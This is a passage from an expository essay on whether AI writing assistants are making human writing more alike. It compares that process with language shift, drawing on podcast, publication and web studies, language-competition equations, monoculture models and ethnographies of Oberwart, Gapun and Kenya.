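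A rise in similarity between Indians' and Americans' writing doesn't show which group changed, since both could have become more like the model. The texts are better evidence. Agarwal and colleagues read them and found that Indians who used AI chose more Western foods and described their own food and festivals as an outsider might. The Americans had less to change, because the suggestions already suited them.

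Indians also benefited less from the tool. AI supplied 53% of their final text, compared with 42% for Americans, and they corrected its suggestions in slightly more of the tasks. Both groups finished about a third faster, but each accepted suggestion saved the Indians less time. If the AI suggests Christmas, someone who wants to write about Diwali has to keep typing instead of pressing a key to accept. The history of Oberwart gives reason to look for small penalties like this for being different, but in the experiment the penalty was only extra time, and nobody thought less of a person for mentioning Diwali.

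### "Delve" in podcasts

The sender of a letter containing "delve" may have pasted in text from an AI model, so unscripted speech is better evidence of people's own vocabulary. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues have since expanded their 2024 study, *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, to 737,083 hours of English-language podcasts. They kept only episodes in which people took turns speaking and which a program classified, based on the sound, as not read aloud.

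Researchers looked for the words ChatGPT favours by having its models edit thousands of texts written by people and noting which words became more common. "Delve" was at or near the top. They then used a method called synthetic control to estimate how often podcasters would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never come out.

The method builds a stand-in for "delve" from words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids. Suppose that before ChatGPT, "delve" came up in 2% of episodes, one neutral word in 1.5% and another in 2.75%. A blend of 60% of the first and 40% of the second also gives 2%. If the blend follows the ups and downs of "delve" for years before the release, it is a fair guide to what "delve" would have done afterwards. If the blend then rises to 2.5% and "delve" to 3.6%, people are saying "delve" 44% more often than expected. (The real blends draw on many more words.)

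The actual figure for science and technology podcasts was also 44%, measured 13 to 18 months after the release. It was 31% for business and 32% for education, though the education result could be chance. The rise was a weak 9% in a sample of all kinds of podcast, and "delve" became slightly less common in sports podcasts. The researchers also ran the test as if ChatGPT had come out in each of 28 earlier months, and found no such jump in the words ChatGPT uses especially often.

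From mid-2024 people said "delve" less, and its use fell below the expected level in every group where it had risen. Two plausible causes are that the press had by then made the word notorious as a sign of AI, and that OpenAI's newer models used it less. Use of other words that AI models favour, such as "boast" and "meticulous", has remained elevated.

Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, though the increase was clear for only 13. The words ChatGPT tends to avoid did not become rarer. Podcasters seem to have picked up words from ChatGPT without giving others up, so their vocabulary does not appear to have narrowed.

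Yakura and colleagues also tested whether people pick up words from talking to a chatbot. In their experiment, 496 people played a game in which they picked out the pictures a chatbot described. For each object, the chatbot used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the players described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other synonym 23% of the time. Only 15 had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

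People also pick up each other's words, and studies of human conversation found an effect of similar size. The experiment didn't necessarily make the players more alike as a group, because some picked up "mug" while others picked up "cup". Their word choices would become more alike only if the chatbot used "mug" with everyone, as a popular model effectively does when it usually uses the same word.

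### Has published writing become more alike?

If AI makes writing styles more alike in experiments, the effect should eventually appear in what people publish. Alongside their rewriting test, Sourati and colleagues analyzed 318,490 Reddit stories, 80,238 computer science abstracts and 379,583 local news articles, starting in 2018. They calculated the variance in the texts' complexity for each month.

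The variance fell in all three after ChatGPT's release. It had already been falling in the abstracts, where the decline became nearly three times as steep. On Reddit, a clear decline began only after the release. In the local news, the variance dropped suddenly right at the release, which is hard to attribute to ChatGPT because few reporters could have started using it by then. Average complexity rose over the same period, so these writers resemble Anna, Ben and Carla.

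The researchers also tested whether the share of AI-written text in earlier months helped predict later variance, beyond what earlier variance alone could predict. It did for the abstracts and the stories, but not for the news. This doesn't prove that AI use caused the changes in variance, because a wave of new contributors could have changed both the share of AI-written text and the variance. The Reddit result is also less reliable than it looks, because the test used the previous 20 months of AI use and the data ended only two years after ChatGPT came out.

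Kosch and colleagues came to a different conclusion about academic writing. They analysed the full text of 14,262 papers from every meeting of CHI, the largest conference on how people interact with computers, from 1982 to 2026. A measure of vocabulary variety within each paper rose by 18.9% between 2021–23 and 2024–26, which they take as evidence against homogenisation. But this measure doesn't show how much papers differ from one another.

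Their better test measures how much wording different papers have in common. For each year, they drew 25 papers at random, took the first 2,000 words of each, and calculated the percentage of four-word sequences that appeared in at least two papers. They repeated this 60 times and averaged the results.

| Year of conference | Four-word sequences in at least two papers |
|---|---|
| 2009–20 | 0.37–0.41% |
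| 2021 | 0.42% |
| 2022 | 0.44% |
| 2023 | 0.43% |
| 2024 | 0.43% |
| 2025 | 0.45% |
| 2026 | 0.39% |

Shared phrasing began to rise in 2021, but the first CHI papers that could have been written with ChatGPT were from 2024. In 2026, when AI use was probably at its highest, shared phrasing was back in its earlier range. AI is therefore a poor explanation for the rise. The test misses some kinds of likeness, though. It counts two papers as completely different if they make the same argument in the same order but have no four-word phrase in common.

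An earlier version of the analysis showed shared phrasing falling. The researchers found that the program was counting the publisher's copyright notice, which appeared in 20 of the 25 papers sampled from 2020 but in few from the year before. Real changes in phrasing are so small that a paragraph of legal text can outweigh them.

The use of single words changed more. "Delve" went from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024 and back to 0.06 in 2026, much as it did in podcasts. "Underscore" rose from 0.12 to 1.23 and hasn't come down. Similar changes appeared in other languages. Lee cites Juzek's study of news in 34 languages, in which the 20 words that AI uses most distinctively became more common in 26 of the languages, with an average rise of 15.1%.

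### A third of new web pages

The web contains far more AI text than podcasts or conference papers do. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran a detection program on 490,000 English-language pages for the Pew Research Center. In July 2026, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship. More than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release showed such signs.

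Habits typical of AI have spread with it. Dashes that break up a sentence are about twice as common on recent pages as in 2023, and so are words such as "delve" and "testament". The increase in these words deserves some caution because most of it came between the first and second halves of 2023, when the program still found few AI pages. The earliest sample could include only pages from the first few months after ChatGPT's release, so it may have been an unusual mix. Since the second half of 2023, these words have become only about a fifth more common, while the dashes have more than doubled.

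Readers may also see less AI-generated text than these shares suggest. According to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), about four-fifths of the growth in such text is on sites with few links to the well-connected part of the web, and the most central sites contain the least.

Dolezal, Alam, Graham and Bohacek measured how alike the pages are, which neither of those studies did, using websites published up to mid-2025. Astrobobo's *AI text now comprises 35% of new web content* (2026) reports that where they found more AI text, the pages varied less in meaning and were more positive in tone. They found mixed support for the idea that style is becoming uniform. Sourati and colleagues found nearly the reverse, but they checked whether a rewritten text kept its own meaning, while Dolezal and colleagues checked how much meaning varied across sites, many of which may never have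 had a human draft.

### Why AI can also add variety

AI sometimes makes a collection of texts more varied. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) examined what happens when AI models imitate news articles. This imitation could make news coverage more or less varied, depending on what had already been published.

For example, suppose five newspapers have covered a story and a model adds five more articles. The model's articles are all alike, with a distance of 0.1 between any two, and each is 0.4 away from every newspaper article.

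| | Average distance among the five newspaper articles | Average distance among all ten articles |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers copied one agency report | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Newspapers sent their own reporters | 0.50 | 0.36 |

Although the model behaves the same way in both cases, its articles add variety when newspapers have all copied one report, even if the articles are repetitive, and reduce it when the newspapers have done their own reporting. The added variety wasn't always an improvement. The AI versions left out where information came from, and one model dropped the names of people, places and organisations more than twice as often as human journalists did when they adapted the same sources.

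Experiments find convergence so readily partly because they usually compare AI users with people who each work alone, who are about as varied as a group can be. There is less variety for AI to reduce in an office where everyone already starts from the same template.

The effect also depends on which part of the work the AI does. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied programs that people submitted before and after ChatGPT's release. Programmers often have to pick an arbitrary starting number for a random process. Many choose 42, a joke from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, and submissions converged rapidly on it after the release. The code also became more alike in form. But Burtch found no comparable loss of variety in what the programs did, so users may have kept their own strategies while AI standardised how they carried them out. Burtch also cites research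 on a digital art platform, where image generators made some aspects of the work less varied and others more varied.

Code has to solve a problem, so essays may follow the same pattern only in part. Still, the pattern fits the writing experiments. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, writers got ideas from a model, and their stories became more alike. When models rewrote Reddit stories, they started from people's own ideas and changed mainly the style.

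### Wording, style and ideas

The best-supported finding is that AI changes which words people use. A randomised experiment, a comparison with neutral words and counts in many languages all support this. But nobody has shown that this change is shrinking people's vocabulary. The words ChatGPT avoids have not become less common in speech, and conference papers use a wider range of words than before.

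When people let a model rewrite whole texts, their writing styles likely become more alike, with the variance in complexity often falling by a fifth or more. It is less certain how much this affects published writing. Reddit stories and abstracts seem to have become more alike, but the phrasing of CHI papers has not done so in a way that fits the arrival of AI. Applying the variance measure to the full CHI papers could show whether the two results conflict.

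People's ideas become more alike mainly when they take them from the model, and the average effect in experiments is small. That could change if people make a habit of asking for suggestions before thinking for themselves, because the model will have offered thousands of other people the same ideas. People who write a first draft and then ask for corrections still start from their own ideas.

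## Do the two processes follow the same dynamics?

Language shift can reinforce itself until the old language is gone. Whether homogenisation through AI can do the same depends on how each writer's choice affects other writers. Researchers have written equations for both processes, and comparing the equations shows which assumptions lead to collapse.

### How a language's size attracts speakers

Abrams and Strogatz (2003), in *Modelling the dynamics of language death*, imagined a population in which everyone speaks exactly one of two languages, X or Y, and anyone can meet anyone else. People switch to a language more readily if it has more speakers and higher status, meaning that it offers more social or economic opportunities. Stauffer and Schulze, in *Microscopic and Macroscopic Simulation of Competition between Languages*, write the equation as

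dx/dt = (1 − x) x^a s − x (1 − x)^a (1 − s)

Here x is the share of people who speak X, so 1 − x is the share who speak Y, and dx/dt is how fast x changes. The status of X is s, a number between 0 and 1, and the status of Y is 1 − s. The exponent a sets how strongly a language's share of speakers affects the rate at which people switch to it. The first term is the flow of people from Y to X, which is the share who could switch (1 − x) times the rate at which each of them does (x^a s). The second term is the flow from X to Y.

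The outcome depends on whether a is above 1. If a is exactly 1, doubling a language's speakers doubles its pull, and the language with the higher status wins however few speakers it starts with. If a is 1.31, doubling the speakers multiplies the pull by about 2.5, so a large language has an advantage out of proportion to its size. The two flows are equal when

x / (1 − x) = ((1 − s) / s)^(1 / (a − 1))

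but with a above 1 this balance is like that of a ball on top of a hill. A few extra speakers make X more attractive, which brings in more speakers, until nobody speaks Y. If X has slightly too few speakers, the same process runs the other way and X disappears. Patriarca, Castelló and colleagues (2012), in *Modeling two-language competition dynamics*, explain that the balance is stable when a is below 1. A small language then has more pull for its size than a large one, so both survive.

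Suppose a is 1.31 and s is 0.6, so X has the higher status. The right-hand side is (0.4 / 0.6)^(1 / 0.31), or about 0.27, which makes x about 21%. The table shows the flows in a town of 1,000 people over one unit of time.

| People who speak X | Switch from Y to X | Switch from X to Y |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26 | 35 |
| 213 | 62 | 62 |
| 300 | 87 | 75 |

X takes over if it starts with more than about 21% of the town. Below that it dies out, despite its higher status.

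Abrams and Strogatz fitted the equation to the decline of endangered languages in 42 regions of Peru, Bolivia, Scotland, Wales, Ireland and Alsace-Lorraine. The value of *a* stayed close to 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.25, although they had expected it to vary between cultures. Stauffer and Schulze report that the status of the endangered languages ranged from 0.26 to 0.46. With *a* at 1.31, a language with a status of 0.46 takes over only if more than 63% of the population already speaks it, and for a language with a status of 0.26 the threshold is 97%.

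The fit is less conclusive than it looks. Abrams and Strogatz adjusted four numbers to match each curve, and most of the curves were smooth declines, which many equations could reproduce. For some places they had only one census and inferred the past from speakers' ages. For Quechua in Peru, they reconstructed the history from the share of Catholic masses that priests offered in the language. Because they chose endangered languages, they also had little chance to see whether a language above its tipping point recovers. The tipping point itself is very uncertain. In the example above it is 21%, but it would be 0.1% if a were one standard deviation lower and 33% if a were one standard deviation higher.

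### What bilinguals change

The equation leaves out bilingual people, although the people who gave up Hungarian in Oberwart also spoke German. Abrams and Strogatz argued that most bilingual societies consist of groups that lived apart until recently, so their languages have only just begun to compete. They also found that both languages can survive if a society raises the status of the weaker one as it declines, as Quebec has done for French.

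*Interlinguistic similarity and language death dynamics* (Mira and Paredes, 2008) studies Galicia, in north-western Spain, where most people speak both Galician and Castilian Spanish. Both languages come from Latin, and anyone who knows one can learn the other easily. The paper adds a bilingual group to the equations, and a number k between 0 and 1 for how similar the languages are. When a language attracts new speakers, a share k of them keep their old language and the rest abandon it. If k is high enough, the lower-status language survives among the bilinguals.

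Whether Galician passes this test depends on the data used. Mira and Paredes used figures from before 1978, when political support began to raise the language's status. Their best fit had *a* = 1.50, a status of 0.26 for Galician, and *k* = 0.80. With those values for *a* and status, the equations give a threshold for *k* of about 0.86. The fitted *k* is below that, so on those figures Galician would still have died out.

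A later fit gives a more hopeful result. Seoane and Mira (2017), in *Modeling the life and death of competing languages*, used a 2008 survey of which languages people of different ages spoke, and found values of 1.31 for a, 0.46 for status and 0.71 for k. With these values, the equations settle at about 16% of people speaking only Galician, 30% only Spanish and 54% both. Seoane and Mira caution that quite different final shares would also fit the data. They counted everyone who reported using both languages as bilingual, even those who mostly spoke one.

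Adding bilinguals to the model can also make survival harder. Patriarca and colleagues describe another version in which two languages coexist only if a is below 0.63, instead of below 1. Seoane and Mira trace the disagreement to whether bilinguals count as speakers of the other language when a monolingual decides whether to learn it. If they do, a bilingual community can sustain itself more easily.

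*Capturing the diversity of multilingual societies* (Louf, Sánchez and Ramasco, 2022) raises a more basic objection. Most earlier equations treat losing a language as the reverse of learning one, but adults rarely forget a language they speak well, and most loss happens when parents don't pass it on. Its model therefore lets monolinguals learn a second language during their lives, while a bilingual's child may inherit only one. It also sets the exponent a to 1. A lower-status language can then survive if bilinguals prefer to use it. If the languages are hard to learn, one still drives out the other, so the collapse doesn't depend on an exponent above 1.

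Louf and colleagues also found that reversing the cause of a change may not reverse the change. In a simulation of Belgium, they gradually made it easier to learn the other language, until bilinguals became the majority, and then gradually made it as hard as before. The country divided again into French-speaking and Dutch-speaking regions, but the border between them was in a different place.

### A pull that stops partway

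*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) represents a writer's style as the proportion of the time the writer picks each option. Suppose the only options are "but" and "however". Of the three neighbours, the blunt one prefers "but" 90% of the time and the ornate one 10% of the time, so their preferred styles are r1 = (0.9, 0.1) and r2 = (0.1, 0.9). Both use an AI model that writes "but" 60% of the time, so its style is q = (0.6, 0.4).

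Each time they use it, their own writing moves part of the way towards a mixture of their preferred style and the AI model's, and eventually settles at

(1 − λ)r + λq

The number λ measures conformity, from 0 for a writer who ignores the AI model's style to 1 for one who adopts it completely. If λ is 0.5, the blunt neighbour ends up writing "but" 75% of the time and the ornate one 35%.

Thejaswi and colleagues measure the difference between two writers' styles with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the entropy of the writers' average style minus the average entropy of their separate styles. Graff and colleagues also used entropy, to measure variety among languages, but they divided it by log J to keep scores between 0 and 1. With natural logarithms, the divergence runs from 0 nats for identical styles to about 0.69 nats for styles with nothing in common. For the neighbours, it is 0.693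 − 0.325 = 0.37 before they use the AI model and 0.688 − 0.605 = 0.08 afterwards.

The gap between the neighbours has halved, from 80 percentage points to 40, but the divergence has fallen by more than three-quarters because it depends roughly on the square of the gap. A large fall in divergence can therefore reflect a smaller change in what people write.

Unlike the language equations, these have no tipping point. The neighbours' final styles don't depend on their starting styles, and they differ as long as λ is below 1. If the neighbours stop conforming, λ becomes 0 and both return to the styles they prefer.

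### Retraining and personal models

Thejaswi and colleagues also consider an AI model that learns from what its users write, rather than staying fixed. If all writers have the same λ, retraining changes the style they are drawn towards but not the gaps between them, so it doesn't make them converge faster. Retraining doesn't cause model collapse either, because each writer's fixed preference keeps putting variety back, much as human text does in an AI model's training data.

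They then gave each writer a personal AI model that learns partly from that writer and partly from everyone. The table shows what their formulas give for the two neighbours, with λ set to 0.5 whenever the neighbours use an AI model.

| AI model | Blunt neighbour writes "but" | Ornate neighbour writes "but" | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 10% | 0.37 |
| Shared, never retrained | 75% | 35% | 0.08 |
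| Shared, retrained on both neighbours | 70% | 30% | 0.08 |
| Personal, learning two-thirds from its owner | 80% | 20% | 0.19 |
| Personal, learning only from its owner | 90% | 10% | 0.37 |

A personal AI model preserves variety in human expression because it comes to resemble its owner, so an owner who conforms to it changes little. A model that learns only from its owner preserves all of that variety.

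Retraining does change the gaps if some people conform more than others. Suppose the blunt neighbour's λ is 0.8 and the ornate one's is 0.2. A shared AI model that learns equally from both will end up writing "but" 26% of the time, close to what the ornate neighbour prefers. Writers who conform less have more influence on the shared norm because their text carries more of their own style into the training data.

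Thejaswi and colleagues simulated 100 writers with ten stylistic features and random levels of conformity. The average divergence fell from about 0.175 to about 0.057 when the writers shared a retrained AI model, and to about 0.095 when each had a personal model that learned two-thirds from its owner. The researchers chose the settings without estimating them from real writers, so these figures illustrate the equations and are not forecasts.

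### When two firms use the same adviser

The equations so far take λ as given. To explain why people might choose to conform more than is good for them as a group, Thejaswi and colleagues build on research into algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) considers two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own judgement or use an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but the same for both firms. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked person on its list who is still available.

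Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. A firm using its own judgement ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. (Each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 for the firm and by 0.46 for the algorithm.) The table shows the average value of the candidate a firm hires.

| | The other firm uses its own judgement | The other firm uses the algorithm |
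|---|---|---|
| Own judgement | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

A firm hires a better employee if it uses the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, they do slightly worse than if neither had (6.18 against 6.21). If the algorithm wrongly ranks a weak candidate second, the firm that chooses second has no independent opinion to correct the mistake.

The loss in this example is tiny. More generally, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when every firm does what is best for itself, the total value of the people they hire is at least half the best achievable. This holds for any number of firms, provided each ranking is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. If rankings are systematically biased, the loss can be much larger.

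In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) think the common objections to monoculture in hiring are weak. For instance, a shared algorithm doesn't leave more people unemployed, because the number of jobs stays the same. They take the loss of information more seriously, since several independent rankings contain more information than one equally accurate ranking. A single algorithm that combined all those rankings could do at least as well, though they doubt whether firms could build it. Combining several AI models would not preserve variety in writing unless the combined model gave different people different drafts.

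### The price of monoculture

In writing, variety can be valuable in itself. Thejaswi and colleagues assume that a writer gains by sounding like the AI model (weight b), because readers find the text clearer or more polished. They also assume that the writer loses something by departing from a preferred style (weight c) and benefits from being different from other writers (weight θ).

If b is 2 and both c and θ are 1, each writer does best with a λ of 0.5, whatever the others do. The table shows the resulting payoffs, in arbitrary units.

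| | Others keep their own style | Others conform halfway |
|---|---|---|
| Keep own style | 0 | −3 |
| Conform halfway | 2 | −1 |

Everyone conforms, and everyone ends up at −1 instead of 0. When one writer moves towards the common style, the others have one fewer distinctive person to differ from, but the writer doesn't take that loss into account. People who refuse to conform are also worse off, and in this example they do worst of all.

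Thejaswi and colleagues define the price of monoculture as the diversity that would be best for the group divided by the diversity that results when people choose for themselves. They measure diversity by the squared differences between styles. Here the best λ for the group is 0, so people who choose for themselves halve the differences. That leaves a quarter of the diversity, and the price is 4.

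If nobody values distinctiveness, θ is 0 and the price of monoculture is 1, meaning that the group loses no more diversity than it would choose to give up. Convergence is then just useful standardisation. If writers hardly mind giving up their own style but others value it highly, the price has no upper limit. This doesn't contradict the limit of one half in hiring, because that limit concerns the total value of the people hired, while the price of monoculture compares amounts of diversity.

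The calculation counts only what the writers themselves gain or lose. If readers also benefit from variety, the loss is greater. The calculation also assumes that writers' habits are unrelated. If two people write alike, one can become more distinctive when the other conforms, so conforming doesn't always harm others.

### Does conformity push others to conform?

The three sets of equations differ most in how one person's choice affects the next person's incentive. In the language equations, every speaker who switches makes the growing language more attractive to those who haven't. In the hiring example, the algorithm's advantage falls from 0.17 to 0.04 once the other firm has adopted it. For writers, widespread conformity harms anyone who holds out, but the gain from conforming is 2 whether or not others conform.

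So the price of monoculture resembles what happened in Oberwart in one way, because sensible individual choices lead to a result that many people might not want. It lacks Oberwart's tipping point, which would require the reward for sounding like the AI model to grow as more people did so. This could happen if readers came to see the model's style as normal and other styles as careless.

The difference appears if c and θ stay at 1 but b becomes 1 + 5Λ², where Λ is the average conformity of all writers. If Λ starts at 20%, each writer does best at about 17%, so conformity falls to zero. If it starts at 40%, each does best at about 44%, so conformity rises to 72%. The tipping point is about 28%. Even at 72% conformity, writers keep some of their own style, whereas a language below its tipping point disappears completely. The formula for b is made up, and it is unknown whether the real reward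 grows this way.

### When the next generation learns from the output

Thejaswi and colleagues also assume that preferred styles never change. Under this assumption, the blunt neighbour can go back to writing "but" 90% of the time because AI use doesn't change that preference. But a child who grows up reading the neighbour's AI-influenced letters may never acquire the preference.

Their equation can be extended to cover this, although they don't do so themselves. Suppose each writer in a new generation takes as a preferred style whatever one writer in the previous generation actually produced. The first generation's gaps shrink to 1 − λ of their original size, the second starts from those smaller gaps, and after n generations the share of the original spread that remains is

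(1 − λ)^n

With λ at only 0.2, the neighbours' descendants write as follows.

| Generations of AI use | Blunt line writes "but" | Ornate line writes "but" | Original spread remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| 1 | 84% | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 75% | 34% | 51% |
| 5 | 70% | 44% | 33% |
| 10 | 63% | 55% | 11% |

If preferences stay fixed, the same λ would leave 80% of the spread however long people used AI. But if preferences pass from one generation to the next, even a mild pull can remove nearly all of it. Retraining a shared AI model on the writers' output doesn't prevent this loss, because it shifts the common style without widening the differences between writers.

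If the fifth generation gave up AI altogether, that would no longer undo the loss, either. Its members would go on writing "but" 70% and 44% of the time, because they would now prefer those styles. The two processes are most alike in this respect. A writer can't return to a style that nobody passed on, just as a child who never learned Hungarian couldn't return to it.

This version still has no tipping point, and the decline is slow. Ten generations of parents and children take about 250 years. The decline could go faster in a profession where newcomers learn from people only a few years ahead of them, as doctoral students do.

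The result also depends heavily on λ. After ten generations, 60% of the spread remains if λ is 0.05, but only 0.1% if it is 0.5. The best available evidence is Sourati and colleagues' rewriting experiment, in which variance fell by 21% to 50%. If every text moved the same fraction of the way towards a common level, that corresponds to a λ of about 0.11 to 0.29. But the experiment doesn't show how the people who wrote the texts would later write unaided.

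The assumption that styles pass on intact has some indirect support. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) describes an experiment that placed three AI agents in the first generation of a chain of learners. The agents introduced a strategy that only one person in 600 had discovered alone, and it persisted through four later generations made up entirely of people. People may be less likely to keep a turn of phrase, which is less obviously useful than the strategy.

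The most doubtful assumption is that nobody invents anything. Real children learn from many people, and blending several styles would reduce variety even without AI. Since writers still differ after centuries of this, something must keep adding differences. Suppose each generation adds variance equal to 9% of the original. With λ at 0.2, 64% of the existing variance passes to the next generation, so the total settles at 0.09 / (1 − 0.64), or 25% of the original. The typical gap between writers then settles at half its original size.

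AI might also reduce this supply of new differences. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) argues that culture advances when a few learners happen to outdo the person they are copying, which becomes rarer if everyone's attempts are more alike. That argument also rests on a mathematical model. Researchers have fitted the language equations to decades of census data, but for writing they have not yet measured how far people conform over the years, whether the rewards for conforming grow as others conform, or how much of an AI-influenced style the next generation inherits. Measuring what is inherited would mean studying how people who grew up with AI models write without them.

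## Are AI models chosen more freely than languages?

If writing grows more alike because people like what AI models produce, it seems odd to compare this with communities that lost their languages under economic and political pressure. A factory worker in Oberwart needed German to keep the job. Nobody needs an AI model to write a letter in the way that worker needed German, and anyone who dislikes one model can quickly switch to another.

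But people can have alternatives and still lose too much by taking them. They can also choose freely each time they write a letter and together produce a result that none of them would have picked. So for both languages and AI models, it helps to ask whether people have alternatives, what they lose by refusing, and whether anybody chooses the collective result. The objection also depends on the claim that people did not give up their languages by choice, which linguists have disputed since the 1990s.

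### A father in Kenya

*Endangered Languages* (Hale, Krauss and colleagues, 1992), a set of essays in the journal *Language*, called on linguists to help communities keep their languages. Ken Hale wrote that politically dominant languages "simply overwhelm" local ones. Michael Krauss's list of the causes of language loss began with genocide and included the destruction of people's livelihoods and forced assimilation at school. It ended with television, which Krauss called "cultural nerve gas", although people had mostly chosen to buy televisions and watch them.

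The phonetician Peter Ladefoged answered them later that year in *Another view of endangered languages* (Ladefoged, 1992). He pointed to Tanzania, which was relying on the spread of Swahili to achieve national unity. Tanzanians who wanted unity saw tribalism as a threat, so a linguist who seemed to help preserve it might not be acting responsibly.

Ladefoged's best-known example comes from Kenya, where he was studying Dahalo, a language with a few hundred speakers. He asked one speaker whether his teenage sons spoke it too. The man replied that they could understand it but spoke only Swahili. He was smiling, proud that his sons had been to school and knew things he didn't. Ladefoged asked who he himself was to say that the man was wrong.

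Nancy Dorian, who had documented the last Gaelic speakers of East Sutherland, replied in 1993. She argued that the father's contentment did not settle the matter, because later generations, who had no part in the choice, often regret losing a language their parents were content to leave behind.

In *Resisting Language Loss*, Hale describes Damin, a special vocabulary that its speakers did not choose to give up. Lardil men on Mornington Island, in Australia, learned it during their initiation. It had fewer than 200 words, each so broad in meaning that together they could express almost any idea. The missionaries who ran the island in the early twentieth century banned initiation, and by 1960 only a few of the men who had learned Damin before the mission came were still alive.

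*Endangered Languages and the Efforts to Preserve Them* (Davis, 2026) treats forced suppression as the clearest wrong and holds that a community's wish to keep its language deserves respect in itself. By the same reasoning, a community's wish to give up its language should deserve some respect too. But the Dahalo father could speak only for himself, and his sons had no say in which language they heard as small children.

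### The stubborn children of Gapun

In some places where one language replaces another, it is hard to find anyone who decided on the change. Since the 1980s, the anthropologist Don Kulick has studied Gapun, a village in Papua New Guinea where Tok Pisin has been replacing the village's own language, Tayap.

The people of Gapun lost their neighbours' languages before they lost Tayap. Language Hat's *How a Language Dies* quotes Kulick's account of how they used to learn the languages of surrounding villages. Nobody in those villages bothered to learn Tayap, which suited the people of Gapun because they could use it as a secret code. They stopped learning their neighbours' languages once they had Tok Pisin.

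The children of Tayap speakers then grew up speaking Tok Pisin. Kulick found that the parents did not see themselves as abandoning Tayap. They expected children to pick it up, and when this didn't happen they blamed the children for being stubborn. Yet the adults mostly spoke Tok Pisin to small children. Nobody had forbidden Tayap or compared a future with it to a future without it. Parents used whichever language seemed handier for each remark to a toddler, and over many remarks this led the children to speak Tok Pisin instead of Tayap.

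Dorian's point about regret doesn't seem to hold there, at least so far. Dobrin and Kulick (2026) report in *They don't see a problem* that when Kulick brought the villagers a dictionary of Tayap that had taken him thirty years, they dutifully paged through it and put it aside. Elsewhere in the country, speakers of Kuot mostly just agree when a visitor remarks that their language is about to die. Indigenous communities in Australia, New Zealand and Hawai'i are much more worried about losing their languages.

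Dobrin and Kulick trace the difference to what people in Papua New Guinea think languages are for. People learned languages to form ties with outsiders, and neighbouring groups used to learn each other's. Now learning goes in one direction, because everyone's attention has turned to jobs, education and Christianity. The villagers still value languages for the connections they bring, but Tayap no longer brings many.

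### Adapting to conditions that others set

The linguist Salikoko Mufwene argues in *Language Endangerment* that much language loss happens because people adopt another language that is useful in the economy they live in, and that pride and prestige matter less than most linguists suppose. He compares two island communities in the south-eastern United States that speak stigmatised varieties of English and have received many richer newcomers. African Americans on the Sea Islands still speak Gullah because they hardly mix with the newcomers, who are mostly white. On Ocracoke, where the islanders are also white, the two groups socialise and intermarry, and the local dialect is in danger.

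In Mufwene's account, a community's shift to another language results from choices that individuals make in each conversation, without knowing where those choices will lead. Mufwene (2016), in *A cost-and-benefit approach to language loss*, adds that many people intend to stay bilingual but run out of occasions to use the old language, and tend to notice only when it is too late to do much about it.

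This account treats speakers as neither passive victims nor people who weighed the options and chose. But "adaptation" covers very different situations. By Mufwene's own description, enslaved Africans in the Caribbean also adapted when they took up their masters' language to survive. Whether someone adapted freely depends on what would have happened if they had refused.

Gullah has lasted partly because its speakers live apart from the newcomers to their islands, and people might likewise protect a private style of writing by keeping AI out of part of their lives. That is difficult when they use the same phone to write to their bank and to their sister.

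### Why a language gains value when others learn it

Refusing to learn a dominant language can put people at a growing disadvantage even if nobody punishes them for it. In *Words of the World*, De Swaan (2001) describes the world's languages as a galaxy. About 98% are small languages, which together are spoken by fewer than 10% of people. They circle about a hundred larger languages, which in turn circle a dozen still larger ones, such as Arabic, Hindi and Swahili, with English at the centre. People who speak several languages connect the system, and they mostly learn upwards. Villagers learn the language of the district capital, for example, but few people in the capital learn the villagers' language.

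De Swaan calls a language a "hypercollective" good, because every new speaker makes it more useful to those who already speak it. *Language and culture in Transnational society* bases a language's communication value, Q, on two shares:

Q = share of all people who speak it × share of multilingual people who speak it

Suppose two villages of 500 people each have their own language, and 100 people in each village also speak the national language. Half of the people speak each village language, and so do half of the multilinguals, so each village language has a value of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Only 20% of people speak the national language, but all the multilinguals do, so its value is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. The table shows what happens when another 100 people in each village learn the national language.

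| | 200 people know the national language | 400 people know it |
|---|---|---|
| Value of each village language | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Value of the national language | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The national language has overtaken the other two, although nobody has stopped speaking a village language. The 600 people who haven't learned it now have more reason to. Even believing that others were about to learn it would give them a reason. De Swaan writes that such dilemmas can set off "stampedes" towards another language, in which people abandon their own.

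De Swaan experienced this with his own book, even though he had good alternatives to English. He is Dutch, and he wrote the first complete version in French while teaching in Paris. Then he decided it was in the wrong language and rewrote it in English. Nobody forced him to, but English would reach more readers, partly because so many other authors and readers had already chosen it.

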